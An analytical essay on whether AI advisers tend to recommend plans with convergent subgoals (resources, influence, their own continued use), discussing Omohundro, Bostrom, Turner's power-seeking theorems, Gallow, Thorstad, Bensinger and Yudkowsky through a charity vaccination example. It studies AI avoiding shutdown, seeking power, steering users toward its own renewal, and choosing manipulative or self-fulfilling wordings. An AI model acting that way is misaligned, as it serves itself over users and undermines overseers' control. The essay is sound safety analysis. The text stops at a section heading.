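# Instrumentally convergent subgoals in plans that AI advisers recommend to humans

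## What an AI adviser is and which subgoals its plans may contain

An AI adviser is an AI system that answers questions and proposes plans but takes no action itself. People decide whether to accept its answers and carry out the plans themselves. A chatbot that someone asks for a business plan is an AI adviser. The same model may also run in a product that sends emails or moves money on its own, where it is an agent.

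Writers on AI risk have long worried that AI agents would gather money, computing power and influence whatever their goals were, because those things help with nearly any goal. An AI adviser cannot gather them itself, but it can recommend that people do, and people who follow that advice will still accumulate money and influence. Whether we should expect AI advisers to tend to give such advice, and why, is a separate question from what AI agents would do, and it needs some terms of its own.

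Suppose a charity director asks an AI adviser how to raise measles vaccination in a region from 80% of children to 95% within three years. The 95% target is the final goal, meaning the outcome she wants for its own sake, at least for the purposes of her question. A plan is a set of steps the adviser proposes for reaching the final goal. An instrumental subgoal is something a plan aims at because it helps reach another goal. Sending nurses to the villages with the lowest coverage and raising money are both instrumental subgoals. Sending nurses to those villages helps with little besides vaccination, but money would help with almost any goal the director might have asked about. An instrumental subgoal that helps with most goals is a convergent subgoal.

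Suppose that, besides the nurses and the vaccine deliveries, the adviser's plan contains these four steps:

| Step | Label | What it could do for vaccination | What it would do for most other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a general fund | Resources | Pay for nurses, fuel and cold storage | Pay for whatever comes next |
| Win the health ministry's trust | Influence | Open public clinics and school registers to the charity | Give the charity a hearing on later requests |
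| Buy a data platform | Capability | Show where the unvaccinated children live | Improve decisions in any programme |
| Renew the adviser's contract | Continued use | Let the director revise the plan as coverage figures arrive | Keep the adviser at work on the charity's other projects |

Continued-use advice is any advice that leads people to keep the adviser, consult it more or give it more resources. Advice with this effect counts whatever the reason it was given.

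### The convergent subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro made the best-known early argument that AI systems with very different goals would share subgoals. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

His standing example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he explains that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off would be a very bad choice by the standard of its own goal. Changing its goal would also mean less chess, while better algorithms would help it in every later game. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot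 would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors. These incentives follow from its goal, even if nobody programs it to fear death or love money.

The argument is even easier to see in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which states each drive as a conditional. For example, anyone who wants to play chess well, and would play better with more resources, should get them. This is already advice, and it also applies to a human such as the charity director if the goal is measles vaccination instead of chess.

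Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five, and put limits on each:

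- Survival. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for it by still being around. Software that can copy itself, however, may have little reason to protect any particular copy.
- Unchanged goals. An agent that keeps its present goals will go on working for them. There are exceptions: an agent might take on the keeping of its promises as a new final goal, so that others will dare to make deals with it.
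- Better thinking. Sounder reasoning and more information lead to better decisions. They also cost time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice "may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge".
- Better technology. This means getting more of what one wants out of the same inputs. The gain has to cover the cost of buying the technology, learning it and fitting it in with everything else, and one party's gain can be another's loss, as it was for the handloom weavers who opposed the mechanised loom.
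- Resources. Bostrom thought that even a modest-looking goal could lead to acquisition without end. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on spending resources to check that it really had made 32, so long as the spending cost it nothing. Where resources are expensive, or rivals already hold them, gathering more may not pay.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people don't feel an urge to file their tax returns, yet filing them is a fairly convergent subgoal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other goals. Similarly, an AI adviser's plan can include a convergent subgoal that no human or machine has an urge to pursue.

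The limits on the value of gathering resources also matter, and more so for a charity than for the hypothetical superintelligence Bostrom mostly had in mind. Fundraising takes staff away from vaccinating, and ministries that grant favours expect them back. So the claim that resources help with most goals is much safer than the claim that gathering more of them is worth it in a given case, and a good plan for the director depends on the second claim. The power-seeking theorems are a later attempt to state the general claim mathematically. Neither man's list has a separate heading for influence, but it works much as money does for an organisation that needs permission to enter public clinics.

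Omohundro and Bostrom both describe an agent that holds a goal, works out the steps and carries them out. With an adviser, the director holds the goal, the adviser works out the steps, and the charity's staff carry them out, so the five subgoals may belong to different parties. For the charity, survival means not running out of money in the second year, and an unchanged goal means not letting a large donor shift its work to malaria. Renewing the adviser's contract buys the charity better thinking and also serves the adviser's own survival. If Bostrom is right that good advice lowers the need for one's own intelligence, a charity that renews has less reason to train analysts who could later do without the adviser.

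### The idea of a safe answering machine

The hope that a machine might be safe if it only answered questions predates chatbots. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed what they called an Oracle AI, one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". (LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits the name to Bostrom.) They found considerable challenges even in this narrow design, though they were worried about a superintelligence, which might use its answers to pursue its own goals.

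In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the research organisation for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, and offered Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't designed to maximise some overall quantity in the world that rises when the user complies.

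Karnofsky put the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. A tool does this:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including A, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that score well on P.

An agent runs the same step 1, then executes A in step 2. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that the tool version "wants" an outcome. He also correctly pointed out that Omohundro had assumed agency by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

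Step 1 is the same in both programs, and this is what matters for plans that people carry out. If P is the vaccination rate in three years' time, and a large general fund raises the expected rate more than anything else the charity could do first, then A contains the fund, whoever executes it. Karnofsky's distinction removes the machine's power to act and, if he is right, its motive to deceive, but it does not change the ranking of plans. His own post contains a small example. To the objection that a tool would need to go out and collect data, he replied that it could output why and how it suggests collecting more. The tool would then be recommending an instrumental subgoal, which is to get better information.

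He saw this as a safety feature, and for a route planner it clearly is. Elsewhere, its value depends on whether the person can judge the advice. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Stuart Armstrong with the worry that a tool's summary may omit a downside that matters to people, or frame a suggestion as attractively as possible, and adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they will check it. A driver finds out within the hour whether the route was good, but the charity director will have spent the money and signed the contract long before she learns whether the plan worked.

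The two ideas overlap in a confusing way. Karnofsky took an Oracle to be an agent in a box and kept his tool apart from it, while *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, allows an Oracle to be either a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. The term AI adviser covers both, which is convenient, since for the language models that people now consult it is not obvious which description fits. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, wrote a reply on whether the tool description could hold up at all.)

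### How a language model comes to choose a plan

Any hard goal can be pursued through many possible plans, and an adviser recommends one or a few. The plan selector is whatever process inside the adviser chooses them. In a program like the one Karnofsky described, the selector is a scoring formula that an engineer can read. In a language model, it is spread across billions of learned numbers, called weights, and the best guide to what it favours is how developers trained the model.

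They do so in stages, starting with text prediction. An algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but when asked for a vaccination plan it may write either a plan or three more questions of the same sort, since both occur in documents. Developers usually correct this by training it further on sample conversations. Next, human raters compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts the raters' choices. In the common version, the predicted chance that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the number the reward model assigns, so only the difference between the two numbers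 matters. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The scoring rule is the measure used to reward answers, whether it is a rater's preference, a reward model or an automatic check.

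A developer can check a sum in a millisecond, but cannot wait three years to see whether a three-year plan achieved 95% vaccination before rewarding it. In practice, a person or model usually reads the plan and scores it as a piece of writing.

### Three reasons for the same step

Some invented numbers can illustrate the general fund example. If 40,000 children in the region reach vaccination age each year, moving from 80% to 95% means vaccinating 6,000 more a year. At $50 for each additional child, the extra work costs $300,000 a year, or $900,000 over three years.

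If the adviser recommends raising about $900,000, it probably does so because the goal requires the money. Without it, the charity is less likely to reach 95%, and nothing else the charity can do would make up for it. An adviser with no leanings would have included the step, and so would a competent human consultant.

If the adviser recommends a reserve of $5 million, the charity's need no longer explains the whole figure. Need may justify more than $900,000, since the $50 figure is imprecise and a prudent director wants a cushion, so the line between need and excess is blurry even in this made-up case. The rest may come from a plan selector that favours building reserves beyond what is needed. Grant proposals and consultants' reports recommend building reserves and cultivating officials for almost every problem, and a model that learned from them may do the same. Raters may also like a plan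 that looks thorough. The charity pays for this bias, but no one has to profit from it.

Alternatively, the step may be there because it benefits the adviser, for example because part of the $5 million would pay for a bigger subscription. Renewing the contract benefits the adviser, or the company behind it, even when the director needs the help. The benefit explains the step only if the plan would have left it out without that benefit, so something must connect the benefit to the choice of plan. The model might have acquired something like a goal of its own in training, or the company might have trained it on a scoring rule that rewards keeping customers. If Karnofsky's argument that tools have no wants holds for language models, it rules out a goal of the model's own but not the influence of the company's training.

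A plan might include the recommendation "Renew the adviser's contract for the full three years, so that the plan can adapt as new coverage data come in." The goal may need this step, because new coverage data do come in and someone has to interpret them. The selector may instead have copied a common pattern, since consultants' reports very often end by proposing a further engagement. Or the step may be there because it keeps the adviser in business. The wording and justification would be the same in all three cases, and the justification may be true in each.

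However, the cases call for different responses. If the goal needs the step, removing it makes failure more likely. If the step comes from a habit of the selector, removing it saves money at little risk. If it is there for the adviser's benefit, the director has reason to recheck the rest of the plan too. She cannot tell which case she is in by rereading the sentence. She would have to change something and see whether the advice changes, for instance by asking the same question of an adviser with no contract to renew.

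## Theory: do plans for most goals involve gaining resources and influence?

People use the sentence "most plans involve gaining power" to make two different claims, and they often defend one with arguments for the other. The first is instrumental convergence as Bostrom described it, which holds that good plans for many different goals share steps such as raising money. The second is that most of the plans that would achieve one very hard goal contain dangerous steps. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence, calls this second claim success-conditioned convergence.

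The claim about goals and the claim about plans could each be true without the other. Money might help with almost every goal and do no harm. Every plan for some very harmful goal might be dangerous even if most goals had nothing in common. Turner and others have proved theorems about goals, but the claim about plans rests on a thought experiment.

### Counting goals

The best-known theorems concern an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, where future reward counts for less by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) at each step.

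Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it for a state s like this:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n states to pick from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

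For example, suppose two foundations each offer a grant to the charity director in the vaccination case, and she may accept only one. The earmarked grant pays only for measles vaccination. The general grant excludes measles, but she can decide next year whether to spend it on malaria nets, wells or school meals. The earmarked grant leaves one outcome open, and the general grant leaves three.

Now suppose many people with different goals each face her choice. Each person gives each of the four outcomes a value, and these values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to be a person's favourite. Since the general grant leads to three of the four outcomes, it leads to a person's favourite 75% of the time.

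Turner and colleagues get a similar result without assuming anything about how common each goal is. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value goes to nets, wells or meals. They say a step tends to be optimal if, for every goal, at least as many rearrangements of that goal favour the step as favour its rival. They proved that this holds when the futures available after the step contain a relabelled copy of those available after its rival, and the agent can reach either set of futures only through these two steps.

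An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward also tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state with nothing after it, so such an agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The theorems assume an optimal agent in a finite world that it can observe fully, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks and trained systems rarely fit these assumptions. Their count also treats every rearrangement of a goal as equal, although designers try to choose good goals and some rearrangements are much more likely than others. They proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but they only conjecture, in their discussion, that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

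*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the assumption of optimality is unnecessary and replaces it with a condition called retargetability. A chooser here is anything that takes a setting, such as a goal, and outputs a choice. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, for every setting that makes it choose from the small set, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose from the larger set. If each of those settings has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

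In the grant example, n is 3. Anyone whose favourite is measles vaccination would support the general grant if we swapped the value they place on vaccination with the value they place on nets, wells or meals.

Many choosers pass this test, including one that always picks its favourite outcome, one that picks an outcome at random, and a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and keeps the one it estimates to be best. A chooser fails if it makes the same choice whatever its setting, or if it is too weak to find the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an older learning algorithm that never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its reward could have sent it beyond that room. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because being able to pursue whatever goal it is given is much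 of what makes an algorithm good.

### What the extra options cost

So far we have assumed that the general grant costs nothing extra. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that Bostrom can't infer that agents will pursue resources just because resources would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he says he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. An agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

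Suppose the general grant comes with reporting duties that reduce the value of each of its uses by 0.25. A person's favourite outcome still requires the general grant 75% of the time, but that grant is now the better choice only about 50% of the time. Before the reduction, the best use of the general grant is worth 0.75 on average and the earmarked grant 0.5, so the reporting duties cancel the general grant's average advantage. If the general grant has n possible uses and the duties reduce the value of each by c, the chance that it is the better choice is n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

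| Possible uses of the general grant | Better choice at no price | At a price of 0.25 | At a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 99 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

Each extra option adds less value than the last, because the best of 99 draws is only slightly better than the best of 9, while the value given up to get the options stays the same. Even a grant with 99 possible uses is the wrong choice for about half the crowd if getting it means giving up 0.5 in value.

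Gallow mainly discusses a superintelligence with unknown desires, and he wouldn't let anyone assume how much it would mind gathering resources, because that would be an assumption about its desires. But the assumption is easy to make about the director, who would rather have her staff vaccinating children than writing reports.

Gaining more options can also delay reaching a goal. In a small example by Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final states. Another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. The first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because the second is a more direct way to the two final states that both can reach. Similarly, a charity that has already paid its nurses for the year would keep more possibilities open by building a general fund first, but it would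 probably vaccinate more children by sending the nurses out now.

### What happens when desires are random

Gallow also tested Bostrom's list directly by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assuming as little as he could about her desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to like one way the world could go better than another, and that learning how much she likes one tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest. He proved that if Sia faces a single decision with no later choices, then for any two acts, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second.

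This is consistent with the 75% result. Suppose the foundation behind the general grant will draw lots among nets, wells and meals, and the director has no say. The grant is then worth the average of the three values, which exceeds the value of measles vaccination only half the time, so the general grant loses its advantage even with no price attached. If we add a second earmarked grant, say for eye surgery, the general grant, still decided by lottery, is the best of the three offers only about 28% of the time. Gallow proved more generally, under a somewhat stronger assumption about Sia's desires, that when there are several acts to choose from, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be best.

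So the 75% comes from the director's freedom to choose later, and Gallow agrees that this freedom matters. In his version, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She is very likely to wait on the first day, since the prize she likes best is probably one of the many still to come. With four prizes, the chance that she waits is 75%, as in the grant example.

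However, a bias towards having later choices is not the same as a bias towards survival or money. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets to choose again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to pull the trigger than to stop, because more possible futures involve playing on.

The other bias he found is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires. If the values she places on the endings are drawn independently from the same distribution, the ending she values most will be one of those two with probability two-thirds.

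Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. He and Turner disagree partly about what an agent may care about. The agent in Turner's Markov model values states, and in the Pac-Man and shutdown cases it cares about where it ends up. Gallow also allows an agent to care about the acts it takes along the way. For example, his hypothetical agent Sia might want to calculate digits of π and prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize more hardware, even if the hardware would speed it up later.

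I expect neither model to be quite right for ordinary users, because their goals are far from random and they care about both the result and how they get it.

### How to count outcomes

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) challenges the theorems' reliance on counting states. There, most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is only one state. Thorstad proposes replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and by the same theorem most goals favour entering it.

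A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but a defender who makes it must give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, then giving a Dreamland to agents that resist shutdown would be an easy remedy.

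The same method reverses the odds for the grants. Suppose the earmarked grant lets the director choose among nine colours for the vaccination cards. It now has nine possible outcomes, and the general grant has three. If all twelve have independent values, the favourite is one of the earmarked grant's outcomes 75% of the time, though the only change is the choice of card colour.

This is a good objection to counting states without asking how they differ, but it is weaker against the usual examples. Unlike card colours, nets, wells and school meals differ in ways that matter to people, because somebody who cares about malaria may not care about wells. The count is informative to the extent that the values are independent, which depends on the goals in question. For example, a director whose goal is measles vaccination cares about as little about the difference between wells and school meals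 as about the difference between blue and green cards.

Thorstad also separates three claims that an argument about power might establish: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He would find money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Similarly, someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three of these four options are bad, but we can infer very little from that about what a person of even moderate decency will do. An adviser might have many ways to obtain the general grant by lying to the foundation, but it doesn't follow that it will recommend any of them, even if they would work.

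### When the user supplies the goal

Turner and his coauthors wrote about agents, so applying their theorems to an AI adviser is an inference. But their counting argument doesn't require a system to have a goal of its own or to carry out the plan itself, so it can apply to an adviser whose recommendations depend on the user's question. Turner and Tadepalli remark that a useful general AI would be one that people can direct to many tasks, and that this flexibility produces the tendency to seek power. If people ask for a wide variety of outcomes and the adviser recommends steps that lead to them, then steps that keep many outcomes open will appear in many of its plans.

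But this describes the adviser's users as a group. If four users each want a different one of the four outcomes, the adviser tells three of them to accept the general grant and tells the director, who wants measles vaccination, to accept the earmarked one. All four get good advice, and the 75% is no reason for the director to accept the general grant. Thorstad makes the same point about agents. If an agent already has a goal, its choice doesn't depend on what it would have done if someone had rearranged the values.

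People don't ask AI advisers about all possible goals equally often. Many ask for recipes, and the best plan for making a lasagne doesn't involve building up savings. Others ask for business plans, in which money is close to being the goal itself. The share of plans that involve gathering resources could therefore be higher or lower than an estimate based on counting possible goals, and finding out requires examining actual answers.

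What the adviser compares when it chooses also matters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. A chooser that ranks the moves themselves, ignoring where they lead, will pick a fatal one for most settings. A chooser that ranks final results will mostly climb down the ladder, because more results are possible if the player stays alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider choosers that rank moves less worrying and less useful.

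It isn't clear which kind a language model resembles, since its developers mostly score the text of a long-term plan rather than its results. If the model chooses among plans by how well they read, the theorems about outcomes don't directly apply. They apply to the extent that raters reward plans that would work and the model has learned to recognize them.

An adviser could also recommend a reserve fund out of habit to everyone, whatever they asked. Turner and Tadepalli's results don't cover an adviser like this, whose choice never changes, yet its plans would still contain many convergent subgoals. The number of such subgoals in an adviser's answers, whether high or low, would therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

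Finally, whoever carries out the plan gets the options. If the director accepts the general grant, the charity gains the freedom to choose later. The counting argument gives no reason to expect the plan to bring the adviser anything.

An older theorem about resources may fit user-supplied goals better, because it covers what a goal leaves out. Thorstad recounts that in 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that moves resources between separate regions of a universe. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can make a net gain elsewhere by taking resources from it, every optimal strategy does so. If the agent cares about the region, but only up to some amount c, it will still take the region's resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

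Thorstad replies that this is unsurprising, since he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that designers can give the human region a large weight. With an adviser, though, part of the weighting comes from the user's request. Given the request "Raise measles vaccination to 95%", a plan selector that took it literally would give no weight to maternity wards, and would move their nurses to the vaccination teams if this raised coverage at all. A human consultant would know not to do this, and a language model trained on what people write may know too. But the plan still depends on the adviser correctly guessing what else the user cares about.

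### Counting plans

The claim about plans has a different history. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised), asked his readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as building fast-running whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a human brain. Bensinger claimed that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone.

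His reason is a version of instrumental convergence applied to the plans themselves. A plan for emulating brains is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes anyone who might get in the way. So if we keep only the plans that succeed, many of them will include these steps. He acknowledged that some successful plans are harmless, but thought that the vast majority are not.

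If Bensinger is right, Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents offers little protection, because the danger is in the plan. An adviser that only wrote the plan would still be dangerous if a laboratory trusted it and carried the plan out.

The argument depends heavily on weighting plans by length, which could favor either safe or dangerous plans. Suppose the chance of drawing a plan halves with every extra binary digit needed to write it. If a safe plan takes 20 more digits than a dangerous one because it has to specify everything to leave alone, it is about a million times less likely to be drawn. But a dangerous plan also needs digits to describe steps like taking over the world's factories and getting rid of the opposition. One reader asked why lethal plans should dominate if the only condition is success, and guessed that the reasoning was that they succeed more often and so have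 more variants that work. That is plausible for some tasks, but nobody has counted the variants.

Others objected that human plans don't look like random samples from the set of all plans that work, and that a language model learns from human writing. One commenter expected such a model to end up thinking very much like people. Another replied that a large neural network's plans would still differ from ours far more than one person's plans differ from another's, because the network lacks human biology and culture.

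### Who picks the plan

In 2026 Turner argued that the claim about plans can't be a fact about the world alone. He imagines himself in a long hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. The building prevents him from having both fruits, but which one he gets depends on how he chooses. Similarly, given a list of successful plans, something still has to pick one.

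Turner argues that drawing plans at random, with a preference for short ones, is itself a way of selecting plans, and an odd one. A method that strongly disfavored lying would pick different plans from the same list, and one that favored harming people would pick different plans again. He applies the same standard to claims of instrumental convergence, including his own theorems, which hold only for choosers that meet the theorems' conditions.

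The world does determine what he calls the alignment tax. This is the chance of success of the plan a pure success-maximiser would choose, minus that of the best plan that stays within a safety constraint, which he assumes for the sake of argument is correct. If there is no safe way to do a task, as he suggests is the case for torturing everyone forever, any selector that insists on success will be dangerous. If safe plans are easy to find and work just as well, the tax is zero, and a dangerous plan can only come from the selector. Most tasks lie somewhere in between. For these, the world determines how much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success, and the selector determines whether the adviser recommends a safe plan anyway.

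As an invented example, suppose 1,000 plans would succeed at a task and 990 of them are dangerous. A selector that picks at random will choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. A selector that recognises and skips every dangerous plan will always end up with a safe one, although it may have to look through about a hundred plans first. So the proportion of dangerous plans affects how long the search takes but doesn't by itself determine whether the chosen plan is safe.

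It matters a great deal, however, if the selector sometimes makes mistakes. A selector that accepts every safe plan but mistakes one dangerous plan in a hundred for a safe one would accept all 10 safe plans and about 10 of the dangerous ones, so the plan it settles on would be dangerous about half the time.

One commenter answered Turner with an analogy from physics. Suppose someone closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas. With enough particles, the left container will almost certainly not end up with more than 55% of them, because so few of the possible arrangements are that lopsided. The chance is about one in seven with 100 particles, but less than one in a billion billion with 10,000. In principle, a device could track each particle and open the door only for those moving in one direction. Yet "almost all arrangements are even" is still a good explanation of what will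 happen when a person closes the door. In the same way, "almost all successful plans are dangerous" might be a good first explanation of what will happen with real AI systems, even if it is possible in principle to carefully select the safe plans.

The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown AI to be unlike the gas. Turner thought it would still be wrong to blame the plans rather than the method of selecting them, though he agreed that the method matters more for some tasks than for others.

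The analogy works for the gas because the person closing the door pays no attention to the particles. Whether it works for an AI adviser depends on whether the adviser chooses plans with a similar disregard for danger. A language model clearly doesn't, since it has learned from an enormous number of human plans, most of which don't kill anyone, and its developers have trained it to avoid harmful answers. But those influences are weakest where there are no human plans to learn from.

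Turner thinks someone could reasonably defend the weaker claim that training an AI hard for success might, by default, produce a selector that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. Experiments can provide evidence about this claim because it concerns training.

It also shows why a small alignment tax isn't enough for safety. If the best dangerous plan succeeds 70% of the time and the best safe plan 69%, a user would gladly accept the safe one, but a selector that ranks plans only by their chance of success would choose the dangerous one, however small the gap. The danger therefore depends on how close training has brought the adviser to being that kind of selector. Turner adds that some people expect success-maximisers to win out because they are more profitable, but that is an argument about competition between companies and needs its own evidence.

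### Vaccination and brain emulation

The director's goal of 95% vaccination is difficult but doesn't require superhuman ability. Charities and health ministries have run many vaccination campaigns, using nurses, refrigerators and village visits, and have documented their methods. Plans of this kind work without deceiving or overpowering anyone, so the alignment tax is probably close to zero. If an adviser proposed bribing the health minister, we should attribute that to how it selects plans, since the goal doesn't require it.

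Her plan will still include convergent subgoals, such as raising the $900,000 and getting the ministry's permission, because her goal requires them. But the theorems don't justify the $5 million reserve, since her goal is fixed and the extra money would mostly let her pursue other goals.

Now suppose a laboratory asks an adviser how to achieve whole-brain emulation within five years. Any plan with a real chance would need enormous amounts of money, equipment and computing power, and probably the cooperation of governments. An honest adviser would therefore recommend acquiring these resources, and the recommendation wouldn't show that it had a hidden motive. Nor would it make the plan dangerous in Bensinger's sense, since building a very expensive laboratory is very different from killing everyone. His argument also requires that the plans most likely to succeed include getting rid of anyone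 who might interfere. Nobody knows whether that is true, because nobody knows what a successful plan looks like.

This ignorance also weakens the safeguards that work for vaccination. The adviser has no successful human plans to imitate. The laboratory's staff act as a second plan selector after the adviser, because they would refuse a plan that openly called for killing people. But they may not recognise less obvious harmful steps, and so wouldn't refuse them.

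If the alignment tax is high, an adviser that insists on safety will have to offer a plan that probably won't work, or admit that it has none. The laboratory may then ask for a plan that is more likely to succeed, and ask again if the next one is still too cautious. Each request pushes the choice closer to what an adviser that only maximised the chance of success would have recommended.

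## Theory: when would an adviser recommend its own continued use?

The counting argument gives no reason for an adviser to recommend itself. That requires a connection between whether the user comes back and which plan the adviser chooses, most likely through the scoring rule. Depending on the rule, the sentence "Renew the adviser's contract for the full three years" could raise an answer's score or make no difference to it, even if the renewal would help the charity just as much in both cases.

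### Why a tool needs an objective

Karnofsky's tool appears to need no scoring rule except the user's own goal, since it only finds the best plan and explains it. Yudkowsky disputed this in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He worked from a longer sketch of the program, which Karnofsky had written in a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn:

1. Turn what the user typed into a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes.
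2. Predict the outcome of every possible action and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action in a display like that of Google Maps, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Yudkowsky pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch left out how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good action without checking them all, and explain that action. The search complicates this picture because no program can check every possible plan for a hard problem. The plan it reports therefore depends partly on which plans its search can easily reach.

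Explaining the plan is the bigger difficulty. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. To explain a plan like that to a person, a program has to choose a few sentences from an enormous number of possible ones, so it needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The instruction "Explain the plan to the user" doesn't provide a way to do that.

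Yudkowsky considered several criteria a program could use to choose its words. If it chooses them so that its predictions come out accurate, it may make self-fulfilling predictions. In an example he took from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that they will die soon, unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and ends his life, which makes the prediction correct and eliminates the disease at no cost. If the program instead chooses whatever words lead to the best outcome, it may tell the user something false that gets him to act well. If it chooses the words that make him happiest, it may persuade him to take drugs.

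Some readers objected that this covers only a few tools. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that can do original research and predict how a person will react to each possible wording, and Google Maps does neither. A designer could also separate the choice of treatment from the choice of words by having the program first calculate the cheapest treatment and then describe it in a fixed format. The fatal answer comes only from a program that searches through wordings for their effects, and someone would have to build in that search.

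The objection holds for route planners and any other program that reports in a fixed format. It holds less well for language models, which write the plan and its explanation as one text. When developers score that text by how people react to it, training favours wordings for their effect on readers, even though nobody programmed the model to search for such effects. The advice still depends on what somebody decided counts as a good answer.

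### Four ways to score the same plan

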